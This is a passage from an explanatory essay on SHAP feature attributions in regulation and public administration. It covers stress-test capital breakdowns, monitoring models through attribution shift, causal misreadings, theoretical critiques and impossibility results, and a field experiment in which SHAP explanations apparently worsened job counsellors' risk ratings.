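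Vadrevu's reading of the numbers also has problems. The main check on the method is whether the indices with the deepest shocks make the largest contributions, and Vadrevu says that all three scenarios pass. But in the war scenario the Euro Stoxx 50 is the largest contributor, even though it falls by 40 percent and Hong Kong's Hang Seng index falls by 45 percent. A larger holding of European shares might explain this, but Vadrevu advises banks to send a scenario back for review when the ranking of contributions doesn't match the sizes of the shocks.

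In the same scenario, the British and Japanese indices each fall by 30 percent, yet they appear as "mitigators" that reduce the loss. Vadrevu describes the baseline as the SVaR before the stress begins. Against that baseline, a 30 percent fall in shares the bank owns should increase the loss. The result makes more sense if the background sample came from the stressed period, because SHAP would then be comparing the 30 percent fall with something worse. A supervisor who didn't know which background sample was used might conclude that British shares were protecting the bank.

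The baseline also matters for Vadrevu's most practical recommendation, which is that a bank should sell some of its holdings instead of buying protection against volatility if predicted returns account for more than 80 percent of SVaR. SHAP divides only the change from the baseline, not the whole loss. For example, a fall of 40 percent spread evenly over 252 days is about 0.2 percent a day. If SVaR was 2.2 percent and the baseline was 2.0 percent, predicted returns could account for the entire change while volatility still accounted for about nine tenths of the loss. A bank that followed the 80 percent rule might then ignore the larger part of its risk.

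Vadrevu's theoretical case is that the properties of SHAP match what regulators need. The table compares the proposed match with what each property guarantees.

| Property | Vadrevu's regulatory reading | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Local accuracy | The inputs explain every basis point of SVaR | The baseline and contributions add up to the output |
| Efficiency | No unexplained capital remains | The same |
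| Missingness | An input absent from the scenario contributes nothing | An input treated as missing gets zero |
| Consistency | A larger shock can't contribute less | If the model changes so that an input adds at least as much to every coalition, its attribution doesn't fall |

The first two rows both say that the attributions add up to the whole change. This is useful because an auditor can check that the bank hasn't left anything out of the sum. But the attributions would also add up if the whole change were assigned to one input picked at random, so adding up isn't evidence that the change was divided correctly.

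Vadrevu mistakenly defines missingness as a zero attribution for inputs whose value is zero. In the inspection example, a system with no public use has $A=0$, but $A$ still contributes −21.25 or −13.75 points because 0 is below $A$'s average.

Vadrevu also misreads consistency, which compares two models on the same case, as a comparison of two shocks in the same model. If a badly fitted model predicted less damage from a 50 percent fall than from a 40 percent fall, SHAP values could accurately reflect this and still satisfy consistency. A supervisor who wants the model to predict larger losses from larger shocks has to test for that directly.

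So the match holds for one of the three properties. Vadrevu also says that a force plot satisfies the requirement for an auditable breakdown of capital, but didn't test the plots with any supervisors.

### Monitoring a model before the outcomes are known

A lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays. Until then, nobody can measure the model's accuracy on the new people it scores. The doctoral thesis *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) proposes comparing the attributions for new cases with those for old ones. If the attributions have changed, the model is reaching its outputs in a different way, which the thesis calls an explanation shift.

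The comparison can take the form of a classifier two-sample test:

1. Compute SHAP values for a set of cases from the training period and for a set of new cases.
2. Mix the two sets and train a second model, the detector, to tell from the SHAP values alone which set a case came from.
3. Test the detector on cases it hasn't seen, and calculate its AUC, which is the probability that it ranks a random new case as "newer" than a random old one.

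An AUC of 0.5 means that the detector does no better than chance, so the attributions look the same as before. The closer the AUC is to 1, the more they have changed.

Monitoring attributions can reveal changes that monitoring scores would miss. Suppose a model computes $10A+10B$. In the training period, $A$ is 1 for 80 percent of cases and $B$ is 1 for 20 percent, independently of each other. Later the proportions swap. In both periods, 16 percent of cases score 20, 68 percent score 10 and 16 percent score 0, so the distribution of scores doesn't change. But the attributions do. With the training period as the background, $A$ contributes +2 points when it is 1 and −8 when it is 0, and the share of cases where it contributes +2 falls from 80 to 20 percent. The best possible detector using the attributions to tell which period a case came from would have an AUC of about 0.90.

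Monitoring the inputs has the opposite problem of raising alarms that don't matter. For example, a test on the inputs raises an alarm when a column that the model ignores changes format. SHAP with independent filling gives that column no credit before or after the change, so a test on the attributions doesn't raise an alarm.

Mougan Navarro tested the method on artificial data, US census data and a survey of software developers, with changes such as adding a new group of people or moving to another place or year. The thesis reports that attributions were more sensitive to changes in the model's behaviour than methods that look for changes in the data. A detector can also show which inputs' attributions changed, so the people responsible for the model know where to start investigating.

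An alarm can go off even when the model is as accurate as before, because the new cases may be different but the model may still handle them well. The test can also miss a serious failure. Suppose a new type of fraud appears among people whose files look like everyone else's. The model gives the same scores for the same reasons as before, so the attributions don't change, but the scores are now wrong, and only checking them against outcomes can reveal this. Another part of the thesis uses the model's uncertainty as a stand-in for its accuracy and explains which inputs are associated with high uncertainty.

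Mougan Navarro applies the same test to fairness by comparing two groups of people instead of two periods. A model gives "equal treatment", in the thesis's sense, if its attributions have the same distribution in both groups. Suppose the two periods in the example above are two groups of applicants. Their scores have identical distributions, so the model passes the usual test of demographic parity, which compares outputs. It fails the equal-treatment test because one group gets its points mainly from $A$ and the other mainly from $B$. Equal treatment is the stricter standard because attributions add up to the score, so groups with the same distribution of attributions must also have the same distribution of scores. Whether a model should meet this standard is debatable, since two groups may differ in ways that a model can legitimately take into account, in which case failing the test does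 not prove discrimination.

Attributions have to meet a lower standard for monitoring than for the other uses. How well SHAP divides the credit matters little, as long as it divides it the same way each time. The background sample, software version and settings therefore have to stay fixed, or the detector may pick up a software update instead of a change in the cases. The thesis covers tabular data, not the running text that a chatbot like Bürokratt processes.

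### Looking for causes

Researchers also fit boosted trees to data about countries, people or places to find out what drives an outcome. A ranking of inputs by SHAP value then looks like a list of things for a government to work on.

In an article in *Business Strategy & Development*, Köseoğlu, Khaki and Arici ask how a country's readiness for AI affects its progress on four of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals: health, education, industry and innovation, and climate action. They take their inputs from the AI readiness index of the consultancy Oxford Insights and their outcomes from the Sustainable Development Report. After comparing several methods, they chose boosting for its predictive performance and used SHAP to interpret the model. They conclude that data availability and a mature technology ecosystem "shape" health outcomes, and that digital infrastructure and the size of the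 economy "influence" education, but SHAP values can't support these causal claims.

To see why, imagine a world in which half the countries are rich. Every rich country has a national health-data system, and no poor country has one. The true rule for a country's health score is

$$\text{health}=40+40W+2D$$

where $W$ is 1 for a rich country and $D$ is 1 for a country with a data system. Arland, which is rich, scores 82. Borland, which is poor, scores 40. Now suppose someone fits boosted trees to these countries and the trees happen to split only on $D$. The model predicts $40+42D$, which is exactly right for every country in the data.

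With independent filling, $D$ contributes +21 points in Arland and −21 in Borland. Borland's health minister reads that the lack of a data system accounts for the country's entire shortfall from the average, and has a data system built. The model now predicts a score of 82, but the real score rises only to 42.

The SHAP values described the model correctly. The minister's mistake was to treat a contribution to a prediction as the effect of a policy. Matching would give wealth and the data system 10.5 points each, which is also wrong, since the data system's true effect is 2. No attribution method could recover that number from these data, because the wealthy countries are exactly the ones with data systems. The causal argument for independent filling doesn't help either, because it concerns how an input affects the model's output, not how a data system affects people's health.

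In real countries, the aspects of readiness tend to go together, though not perfectly. In *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?*, Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues compared the Oxford Insights index with four other measures of national AI and digital capacity. A single factor accounted for about 76 percent of the variation in all five. If the indicators within an index overlap this much, the credit that SHAP gives to "data availability" rather than "digital infrastructure" may depend largely on which one the trees happened to use. Inputs and outcomes may also overlap somewhat, because the readiness index measures the strength of the technology sector and one of the four development goals is about industry and innovation.

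Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues tried to get closer to cause and effect, without using SHAP. Countries with higher readiness tended to have better digital government and greater diplomatic capacity. The researchers then compared each country with itself across the years 2019 to 2023, which removes the influence of any country trait that stays constant, and looked at what happened around the time it adopted its first national AI strategy. The effects were small and statistically uncertain, so they describe all their results as associations. The results show how much weaker the evidence can become when the comparison is within countries instead of between them, but they don't rule out an effect of readiness, because five years is a short time for a policy to show results.

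The World Bank's *AI readiness is a policy choice* makes a causal argument about the readiness scores themselves. It points to 24 countries that score higher than expected, including Rwanda, which has a very low average income but has a Responsible AI Office and privacy laws that meet international standards. Policy probably can raise a readiness score, partly because such indices include government capability. But the difference between a country's actual and expected scores includes the effects of everything the comparison left out, and a higher readiness score isn't the same as better health or education.

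Some researchers who use SHAP are careful not to present its values as causal effects. In the preprint *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) used XGBoost to predict whether people think AI is good or bad for humanity. They used World Values Survey data from 33,803 people in 24 countries who gave one answer or the other, and the model had an AUC of 0.769. A question about whether science and technology make the world better or worse had by far the largest SHAP values. Having more confidence in the government than one's compatriots could push the prediction towards an unfavourable view of AI. Flanders and Nungsari say that these are contributions to a prediction "among correlated fields, not independent causal effects", so a minister could not conclude from them that winning people's trust would turn them against AI.

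They also checked how stable the rankings were. Removing the question about science lowered the AUC only from 0.769 to 0.747, so the other answers could largely make up for its absence. They then fitted ten models for each country, each using a different random split of the data. Two models for the same country typically shared only about four of their ten most important inputs. The question about science was more consistent. In 20 of the 24 countries, it was among the ten most important inputs in at least half of the models. Without such checks, a reader could mistake one run's ranking for a fact about the country.

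A study of US internet access shows how the ranking of a model's inputs can change while its accuracy stays the same. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Broadband Adoption Disparities*, Han (2026) trained boosted trees on 83,359 census tracts (small statistical areas) to predict where few households subscribe to broadband. The most important of the 65 inputs was one Han had made by multiplying income by education. When Han removed all 14 such combined inputs and retrained the model on the same tracts, it still explained 53 percent of the variation. But income became the most important input, and its average SHAP value rose from 0.018 to 0.030.

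Han says that SHAP values show predictive associations, not causes. For some policy questions, a prediction is enough. If officials could investigate only a tenth of all tracts, choosing them with the model would cover 38.0 percent of the national shortfall in subscriptions, against 35.2 percent if they chose the poorest tracts and 49.8 percent if they knew every tract's true shortfall. Deciding what to do in those tracts is harder because the model's inputs did not include broadband availability, so a large contribution from "rural" could reflect missing cables, high prices or a lack of competition. Han suggests investigating subsidies and digital-skills training in poor urban areas, and new infrastructure in rural ones, but says pilot programmes would have to test whether these work.

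## Does the attribution describe the model truly?

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model computes. SHAP values are faithful in a narrow sense, because once an analyst has chosen a value function and a background sample, the exact values are correct averages of changes in the model's expected output. But officials usually want to infer something else from them, such as what would happen if an operator changed its system or which input settled a decision, and the values often can't support these inferences.

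### Two models with the same attributions

The inspection score used earlier was $f=10+20A+10B+30AB$, where $A$ stands for public use and $B$ for past incidents. Suppose another inspectorate uses a plain weighted sum:

$$g=-5+42.5A+32.5B$$

As before, $A$ and $B$ are independent and each is 1 half the time.

| System | Score under $f$ | Score under $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Public use, past incidents | 70 | 70 |
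| Public use, no incidents | 30 | 37.5 |
| No public use, past incidents | 20 | 27.5 |
| No public use, no incidents | 10 | −5 |

Both models have an average score of 32.5, and both give 70 to a system with $A=B=1$. The SHAP values for that system are also the same for both models, 21.25 for $A$ and 16.25 for $B$. For $g$, they are calculated as $42.5\times(1-0.5)=21.25$ and $32.5\times(1-0.5)=16.25$.

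Suppose both inspectorates inspect every system with a score of at least 25, and the operator withdraws its system from public use. The score drops to 20 under $f$, so the system is no longer inspected, but only to 27.5 under $g$, so it still is. An operator who has only the attributions can't tell which will happen. Subtracting public use's 21.25 points from 70 doesn't help, because it gives 48.75, a score that neither model ever produces.

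The score after withdrawal, $q$, could be any number. If a model's four scores, in the order of the table, are $70$, $q+10$, $q$ and $50-2q$, its average and its SHAP values for the first system are the same whatever $q$ is. The model $f$ has $q=20$, and $g$ has $q=27.5$. If $q$ were 80, withdrawing the system would raise its score by 10 points, even though public use has a contribution of +21.25. That model would give −110 to a system with neither public use nor incidents, which should make an inspector suspicious, but the explanation of a single case doesn't show that score.

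Some loss is unavoidable, because SHAP describes four scores with three numbers, the baseline and two contributions. With 15 yes-or-no inputs, it would have only 16 numbers to describe 32,768 possible cases. SHAP loses interactions because it divides their effect among the inputs involved, as it did with the term $30AB$.

Explanations of more cases recover some of this information. Under $g$, public use contributes +21.25 to every system that has it. Under $f$, it contributes 21.25 points to some and 13.75 to others. An auditor with attributions for the whole caseload would therefore notice that something interacts with public use in $f$. A person who gets a letter about one decision has nothing to compare it with. (Researchers have also extended SHAP to report interactions separately.)

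### An input that settles the output and gets no credit

A group of researchers around Joao Marques-Silva, who works on logic and automated reasoning, has argued since 2023 that SHAP values can be badly misleading even when they are computed exactly. One of their examples, which Létoffé and colleagues use, is a tree with two yes-or-no inputs:

$$t(x_1,x_2)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x_1=1\\ 3/2 & \text{if } x_1=0,\ x_2=1\\ -1/2 & \text{if } x_1=0,\ x_2=0\end{cases}$$

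When both inputs are 1, the output is 1. The value of $x_1$ guarantees this output, so changing $x_2$ would make no difference. If the four input combinations are equally common, the average output is 3/4. It is 1 when we know only that $x_1=1$, and 5/4 when we know only that $x_2=1$.

| Order | $x_1$ adds | $x_2$ adds |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, then $x_2$ | 1 − 3/4 = 1/4 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| $x_2$, then $x_1$ | 1 − 5/4 = −1/4 | 5/4 − 3/4 = 1/2 |
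| Average | 0 | 1/4 |

The input that settles the output gets 0, and the one that makes no difference gets all the credit.

The critics compare SHAP with a definition of relevance from logic. A set of inputs is sufficient if fixing them at their present values guarantees the output, whatever the other inputs are. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that stops being sufficient when any input is removed. In the tree, the only such set is $\{x_1\}$, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is not. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) lists four things that should never happen if SHAP values reflect relevance, and all four happen in this tree: an irrelevant input gets credit, an irrelevant input outranks a relevant one, a relevant input gets zero, and the first and third happen together.

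The problem extends beyond trees with two inputs. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of inputs, irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in models with yes-or-no outputs. Létoffé and colleagues also construct examples with real-valued inputs and outputs, including models whose output changes continuously with the inputs.

The critics have somewhat changed their account of the problem. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) calls Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed" and suggests that some coalitions of inputs should not count. Marques-Silva and colleagues now blame the value function and keep Shapley's rule. They generalise the tree by replacing $3/2$ with $1+2\alpha$ and $-1/2$ with $1-6\alpha$. The SHAP value of $x_1$ is then always 0, while that of $x_2$ is $\alpha$, which can be arbitrarily large. Only the two outputs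 for $x_1=0$ have changed, and the case being explained has $x_1=1$. More generally, a developer can build a model so that its attributions hide what drives its output.

A defender can reply that SHAP is meant to account for the difference between the output and the average output, not to find which inputs guarantee an output. In a weighted sum, for example, even an input with an enormous weight gets 0 when its value is average. In the tree, learning $x_1$ raises the expected output if we don't know $x_2$ and lowers it by the same amount if we do, so 0 is the correct average. Janzing and colleagues defended SHAP similarly against the charge that it violates symmetry.

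A weaker defence, which Létoffé and colleagues quote from recent work, rests on SHAP's "demonstrated effectiveness", its role in discoveries published in leading journals, and more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's paper. Létoffé and colleagues answer that popularity can't establish rigour. They are right, because we can't tell from a citation count whether anyone checked the attributions against the models.

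The better reply does show that SHAP correctly calculates what it is defined to calculate, but it doesn't justify the common reading of a SHAP chart as a list of what decided the case. Specialists have made this mistake too. Marques-Silva and colleagues trace it to early technical work on Shapley values for models, in which a value of 0 was supposed to indicate that an input contributes nothing to the prediction. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

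The exact zero is a coincidence, because it requires $x_2$ to be 1 in exactly half of the background cases. If $x_2$ were 1 in 80 percent of them, $x_1$ would get −0.15 and $x_2$ would get +0.10, which puts the inputs in the right order by size. But the wrong order doesn't require an exact proportion. If the two inputs are independent, $x_2$ outranks $x_1$ whenever fewer than three quarters of the background cases have $x_2=1$.

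Using a single reference case instead of an average can correct the features' ranking or leave it wrong. With $x_1=0$ and $x_2=1$ as the reference, $x_1$ gets −0.5 and $x_2$ gets 0, which corrects the ranking by magnitude. With both inputs at 0, they get 0.5 and 1, and the ranking is still wrong.

The logical standard also has weaknesses. An input is either relevant or not, so one that changes the output in only one rare combination of inputs counts the same as one that decides most cases. When the output is a numerical score, the analyst has to choose how large a change matters. Strict sufficiency must hold for every combination of inputs, including unrealistic ones like the 20-year-old with thirty years of work history, the kind of case that critics of independent filling object to.

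Still, sufficiency can distinguish the two inspection models. Under $f$, with the threshold at 25, public use alone is enough to get a system inspected, because any system in public use scores 30 or 70. Past incidents are irrelevant to the decision about this system, even though they contribute 16.25 points to its score. Under $g$, either public use or past incidents would be enough.

Part of the trouble comes from explaining the score when the question was about the decision. If we apply SHAP to a model that outputs 1 for "inspect" and 0 for "don't inspect", it assigns 0.5 to public use and 0 to past incidents for $f$, and 0.125 to each for $g$. An inspectorate that wants to explain its decisions would do better to apply SHAP in this way. This won't always work, though, because the proof in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* concerns such yes-or-no models.

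The dispute continues. In a July 2026 talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva (2026) called rigorous explanation with SHAP or LIME "a myth". That is fair if "rigorous" means identifying the inputs that guarantee an output. Létoffé and colleagues go further, asking researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions in the many publications that build on SHAP. Reassessment makes sense where a conclusion depends on which inputs ranked highest. It matters much less for uses such as monitoring, which only compare one set of SHAP values with another.

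### What the impossibility theorem proves

Misleading attributions could still be rare, despite the examples so far. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a more general result about what a user can learn from attributions without knowing more about the model.

A user may want to know how the model responds when one input changes within some range around its current value. Someone refused a loan might ask whether a higher income would help, which researchers call a question of recourse. A hospital might ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. If it does, the watermark is a "spurious feature".

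The theorem covers every attribution method that has two properties:

- Completeness: this is another name for efficiency, so the attributions add up to the output minus the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. The theorem also assumes that some background cases lie outside the range of change the user is asking about. Finally, it assumes that for any behaviour within that range, the set of models the user might be facing includes models that behave that way there and follow a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues show that neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition.

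A small example illustrates the idea of the proof. An applicant uses 70 percent of her available credit and wants to know what would happen if she used between 60 and 80 percent. Three lenders score people on credit use alone, and the background sample is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent.

| Lender | Score from 60 to 80 percent | Score elsewhere | Average score | Contribution of credit use at 70 percent |
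|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Falls steadily from 520 to 480 | 540 | 532 | −32 |
| Q | Rises steadily from 480 to 520 | 540 | 532 | −32 |
| R | 500 throughout | 540 | 532 | −32 |

All three lenders give her a score of 500. Because each model has only one input, completeness requires every method covered by the theorem to assign that input $500-532=-32$. Yet a small repayment would raise her score at P, lower it at Q and leave it unchanged at R. The contribution can also change when the scores of people who use 60 to 80 percent of their credit stay the same. If P gave everyone outside that range 460 instead of 540, the average would fall to 468 and the contribution would become +32.

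The same trick works in general. As long as some background cases lie outside the range, we can set the attribution to any number by raising or lowering the model's output for those cases. Linearity extends this to models with more inputs, because a model that ignores the other inputs is a sum in which their functions are zero. The published proof assumes straight-line pieces and joins them without jumps. The output of boosted trees changes in steps, so they don't satisfy that assumption, but the lenders' trick works just as well with steps.

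Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a limit on hypothesis tests. Let the null hypothesis be that the score rises with credit use near the applicant's value, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees an attribution $\phi$ and rejects the null hypothesis with probability $h(\phi)$. The specificity of this test is the probability that the user correctly keeps the null hypothesis, and its sensitivity is the probability that the user correctly rejects it. Both refer to the worst case among the models in question. Since a rising model and a falling model can share the same $\phi$, the specificity can't exceed $1-h(\phi)$ and the sensitivity can't exceed $h(\phi)$. Therefore

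$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets exactly 1.

The problem has two causes. Completeness forces the attributions to add up to a total that has little to do with the user's question, and the baseline lets the model's behaviour in distant cases affect the explanation of this one. Earlier work by Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, which Bilodeau and colleagues discuss, showed that attributions can fail as a guide to recourse for cases near a decision boundary. The new theorem applies to any case that meets its assumptions.

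This is a worst-case result, however. A user who knows nothing more about the model has no guarantee of doing better than chance, but attributions may still be useful for the models people actually train.

Bilodeau and colleagues also average over a simple family of models, $f(x)=ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. They compare the sign of the attribution at $x=1$ with whether the output is rising or falling there, and report that the two disagree between a quarter and a half of the time. That range is right when the background values average zero, but the error rate depends heavily on the background. For $n=2$ and background values between 0 and 1, the sign would be wrong at most 15 percent of the time.

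### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues then tried the methods on neural networks trained on real data. They used five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting point, and explained 20 test cases per network.

To find out how a network actually responded to an input, they made 20 copies of the case and moved the input by up to a tenth of its range in either direction. For recourse, the right answer was whichever direction gave the higher average output, and a user would guess "increase" if the attribution was above some threshold. For spurious features, the question was whether changing the input moved the output further than 80 percent of comparable changes did, and the user would judge by the size of the attribution, ignoring its sign.

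SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments. Simpler methods that use only inputs close to the case being explained, such as LIME or the slope of the output, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

The recourse test is a little unfair to SHAP. In the inspection example, a system that isn't in public use gets a negative contribution from $A$ because its value, 0, is below average, even though switching $A$ on would raise the score. In a linear model, a user who knew the average could correct for this by dividing the contribution by $A$'s value minus the average. The test didn't include this correction, so some of the failure may come from its naive rule. Bilodeau and colleagues chose that rule because other researchers have used attributions this way. The theorem doesn't have this weakness,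 because it covers any rule, including one that takes the average into account.

Users can still learn about a model in several ways. Attributions identify the weights of a linear model. The slope of the output is reliable for very small changes, though SHAP still isn't. A user with good reason to rule out most of the models in the theorem's rich set might also be able to infer more.

The theorem also doesn't apply when all background cases lie within the range of change that the user cares about. In the most extreme version, the only background case is the inspected system after its withdrawal from public use. Under $f$, SHAP then gives public use 50 points and past incidents 0. The 50 points are exactly the drop from 70 to 20, which the user could find more directly by running the model on both cases.

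Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend running the model repeatedly. They prove that an auditor can make the risk of error as small as desired by testing enough random changes to the inputs, provided there is a limit on how fast the output can change. In their example, an auditor checks whether changes of 5 percent in ten inputs can move the output by more than 1 percent. About 20,000 runs would catch over 90 percent of the models that are sensitive in this way, with no false alarms. This takes little time for a model like Rotterdam's, which Lighthouse Reports tested in a similar way. However, it requires access to the working model, which the people being scored rarely have.

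### Disagreement between methods and between runs

Two attribution methods can rank the inputs to the same output differently, and an official then has to decide which ranking to believe. Rankings can differ even within SHAP, when two analysts choose different background samples.

Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP's feature rankings with those of nuSHAP, their group's tool, which applies Shapley's rule to sufficiency instead of expected output. They used 11 datasets, taking 50 cases from each tabular dataset and 20 images of handwritten digits. They measured agreement with rank-biased overlap, which is based on how much the two lists share in their top place, their top two, and so on down to the top five. The score is near 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common.

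| Type of model | Number of datasets | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 2 | 0.69 to 0.84 |
| Logistic regression | 2 | 0.31 to 0.53 |
| Nearest neighbours | 3 | 0.19 to 0.42 |
| Boosted trees | 3 | 0.05 to 0.43 |
| Neural network, images | 1 | 0.00 |

The ranges cover the different datasets and two ways of ranking SHAP values, with and without their signs. Agreement also varied greatly from case to case, from 0.05 to 0.96 in a logistic regression on census income data.

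These numbers are hard to interpret for several reasons. The measure puts about half its weight on first place, so two lists that differ only in the order of their first two inputs score about 0.47. The decision trees had four and six inputs, while the boosted trees had between 85 and 180, so the fall in agreement may come more from the number of inputs than from the type of model. For the boosted trees, the researchers used a version of SHAP based on random sampling instead of the exact TreeSHAP, and sampling noise may have lowered the agreement further. nuSHAP checked sufficiency only on the cases that SHAP had sampled, which is weak evidence for a model with 180 inputs.

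Marques-Silva and colleagues, who ran the same kind of comparison, conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two sets of scores. That conclusion is too strong for the small decision trees. The experiment compares two definitions of importance, so we can't tell from a low overlap which tool is wrong. An official can still conclude from it that there may be no single "most important input", particularly when there are many inputs.

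Results can also vary when the same method explains the same case twice. One common way to estimate Shapley values is to draw some orders of the inputs at random and average over those. In the inspection example under $f$, public use contributes 17.5 or 25 points depending on the order, and past incidents contribute 20 or 12.5. If the software drew only one order, it would put past incidents first half the time, although the exact values put public use first. With five random orders, this would happen in about 3 percent of runs. To be 95 percent sure of getting public use's contribution right to within half a point, the software would need about 220 orders. (There are only two possible orders here, so nobody would sample them in practice, but the same noise arises with 315 inputs, where nobody can try them all.)

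TreeSHAP avoids this noise for tree-based models. For other models, running the explanation several times and reporting the spread would at least show officials how large the noise is.

More computation doesn't remove the variation that comes from retraining. Flanders and Nungsari's rankings changed considerably from one random split of the survey data to the next, though each ranking may have described its own model correctly. If an agency retrains its risk model every year, a change in the top reasons for inspection may reflect a different random split rather than a change in the companies it inspects.

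## Do attributions help officials decide better?

An attribution can describe a model correctly without improving the reader's decisions. To test whether it helps, researchers have to compare people who see a model's output and an attribution with people who see only the output. In most such comparisons with tabular data, attributions have made little difference to how accurately people decide. In one large field experiment, they appear to have made some decisions worse. Explanations of medical images have helped more often.

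An agency needs to know more than whether attributions make its officials more accurate. Suppose a model is right in 80 cases out of 100, and an official can accept or reverse each output. Without attributions, she accepts 70 percent of the right outputs and reverses 50 percent of the wrong ones, so she makes 56 + 10 = 66 correct decisions. With attributions, she accepts 80 percent of the right outputs and reverses 30 percent of the wrong ones, so she makes 64 + 6 = 70 correct decisions. She is more accurate overall, but if the agency employs her as a safeguard against the model's errors, she does that job worse with attributions, because she catches 6 of the 20 errors instead of 10.

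Accepting an output that is wrong is called over-reliance. Studies can measure it separately from accuracy, speed and trust, but many don't.

### An experiment in six job centres

In one EU country, counsellors at the public employment service must rate every newly registered person's risk of long-term unemployment as low, medium or high. This means being out of work involuntarily for a year or more. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment in which counsellors got help from an XGBoost model. The model had 95 inputs, 89 about the person and six about the job centre, according to a companion paper, *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022).

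Six job centres took part from October 2019 to June 2020. The researchers randomly assigned three to show explanations. They randomised centres rather than individual counsellors because of technical limitations. The 77 counsellors in the other three centres saw the model's risk category and its raw score. The 79 counsellors in the explanation centres also saw six inputs chosen by SHAP. These were the six that raised the predicted risk most for a high-risk prediction, the six that lowered it most for a low-risk prediction, and three of each for a medium-risk prediction.

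The counsellor then kept or replaced the model's rating and scored her confidence in the final rating from 1 to 5. In December 2021, the researchers collected data on who had become long-term unemployed.

*Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that the explanations had, on average, a small positive effect on confidence and a negligible effect on the quality of decisions. But an average can hide a harmful effect in some cases, and Wan and colleagues looked for such an effect in cases where counsellors disagreed with the model.

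### College education

To find such disagreements, Wan and colleagues used data from the centres without explanations. They ran one LASSO regression, which drops traits that add little, to see which traits went with the model's high-risk predictions, and another to see which went with counsellors' changes to the model's ratings. The model tended to rate college graduates as higher risk, other things being equal, but counsellors tended to lower graduates' ratings. The researchers concluded that counsellors believed a degree protects people from long-term unemployment.

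The researchers then examined the 5,728 high-risk predictions. When college education wasn't among the six inputs that SHAP selected, final ratings were 3.5 percentage points less accurate in centres with explanations than in those without. When it was among the six, the gap widened by 10.4 points to 13.9. To compare similar cases, the researchers worked out which inputs SHAP would have shown in the centres without explanations. They also adjusted for the risk score and the calendar quarter.

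Wan and colleagues explain this by salience. An explanation draws the counsellor's attention to a few inputs, and it stands out most when it contradicts what she believes. She then gives it too much weight and overlooks other relevant facts. For example, the model might give a high risk rating to a 58-year-old graduate who left her last job by mutual agreement. Age and leaving a job by mutual agreement are both associated with higher predicted risk. But if the explanation also lists her degree as a reason for concern, the counsellor may decide that the model is wrong about graduates, lower the rating, and give little thought to the woman's age.

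The counsellors' overrides fit this account. In the centres without explanations, overridden high-risk ratings were 43 points less accurate than ratings that counsellors kept, but only about 16 points less accurate when college education would have been on the list. So these counsellors seem to have been fairly good at identifying graduates whom the model had rated too harshly. In the explanation centres, the gaps were 39 and 28 points, which suggests that the explanations removed much of that advantage. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result because counsellors chose which ratings to override, and the explanations may have changed their choices.

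Showing college education also affected confidence. Counsellors who kept the model's rating were about 0.17 points more confident than counterparts who saw no explanations, while those who overrode it were about 0.06 points less confident. The experiment didn't measure what counsellors paid attention to, so salience remains a plausible but unconfirmed explanation.

Another possible explanation is that counsellors mistook the SHAP values for causal claims. A counsellor who thinks the list means that going to college makes people unemployed will find that absurd and may reject the whole prediction. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović warned of this misreading in 2022.

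### How much the experiment can prove

The researchers randomised only six centres, so the experiment is smaller than its 5,728 predictions suggest. There are only 20 ways to split six centres into two groups of three. Even if the actual split produced the largest loss of accuracy of all 20, that would happen by chance one time in 20. Wan and colleagues report that the effect of showing college education is significant at the 0.001 level, but they don't mention correcting for the possibility that counsellors in the same centre behave alike.

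Comparing cases with and without college education within each centre removes any difference that affects all cases equally, such as more careful staff, but not differences in how centres deal with graduates. For instance, if one of the explanation centres were in a town where graduates had unusual job prospects, this could look like an effect of SHAP.

The researchers also inferred the conflict from the data instead of asking counsellors what they believed, and the same method could have identified other conflicts. In the 2022 paper, Wan and colleagues list receipt of a social integration subsidy among the traits that led counsellors to give lower ratings, and the model associated the subsidy with higher risk far more strongly than it associated a degree with it. The subsidy should therefore count as a second conflict, but the 2024 paper tests only college education. A result for the subsidy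 would help show whether conflict in general is harmful or whether graduates were a special case.

The timing may also matter. The experiment continued into the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the people who registered were looking for work during the lockdowns that followed. If graduates found it harder to get jobs than in a normal year, counsellors who relied on degrees would look worse than usual.

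*Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling* (Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn, 2024) compared ways of selecting jobseekers for counselling in Flanders and found that counsellors appear to have valuable information that the model lacks. Wan and colleagues accept that a conflict between a counsellor and a model could improve decisions in such a setting, and that an organisation can't tell in advance whether it will improve or worsen them. In their experiment, counsellors got no feedback on how their ratings turned out, so they couldn't learn when to trust their own judgement.

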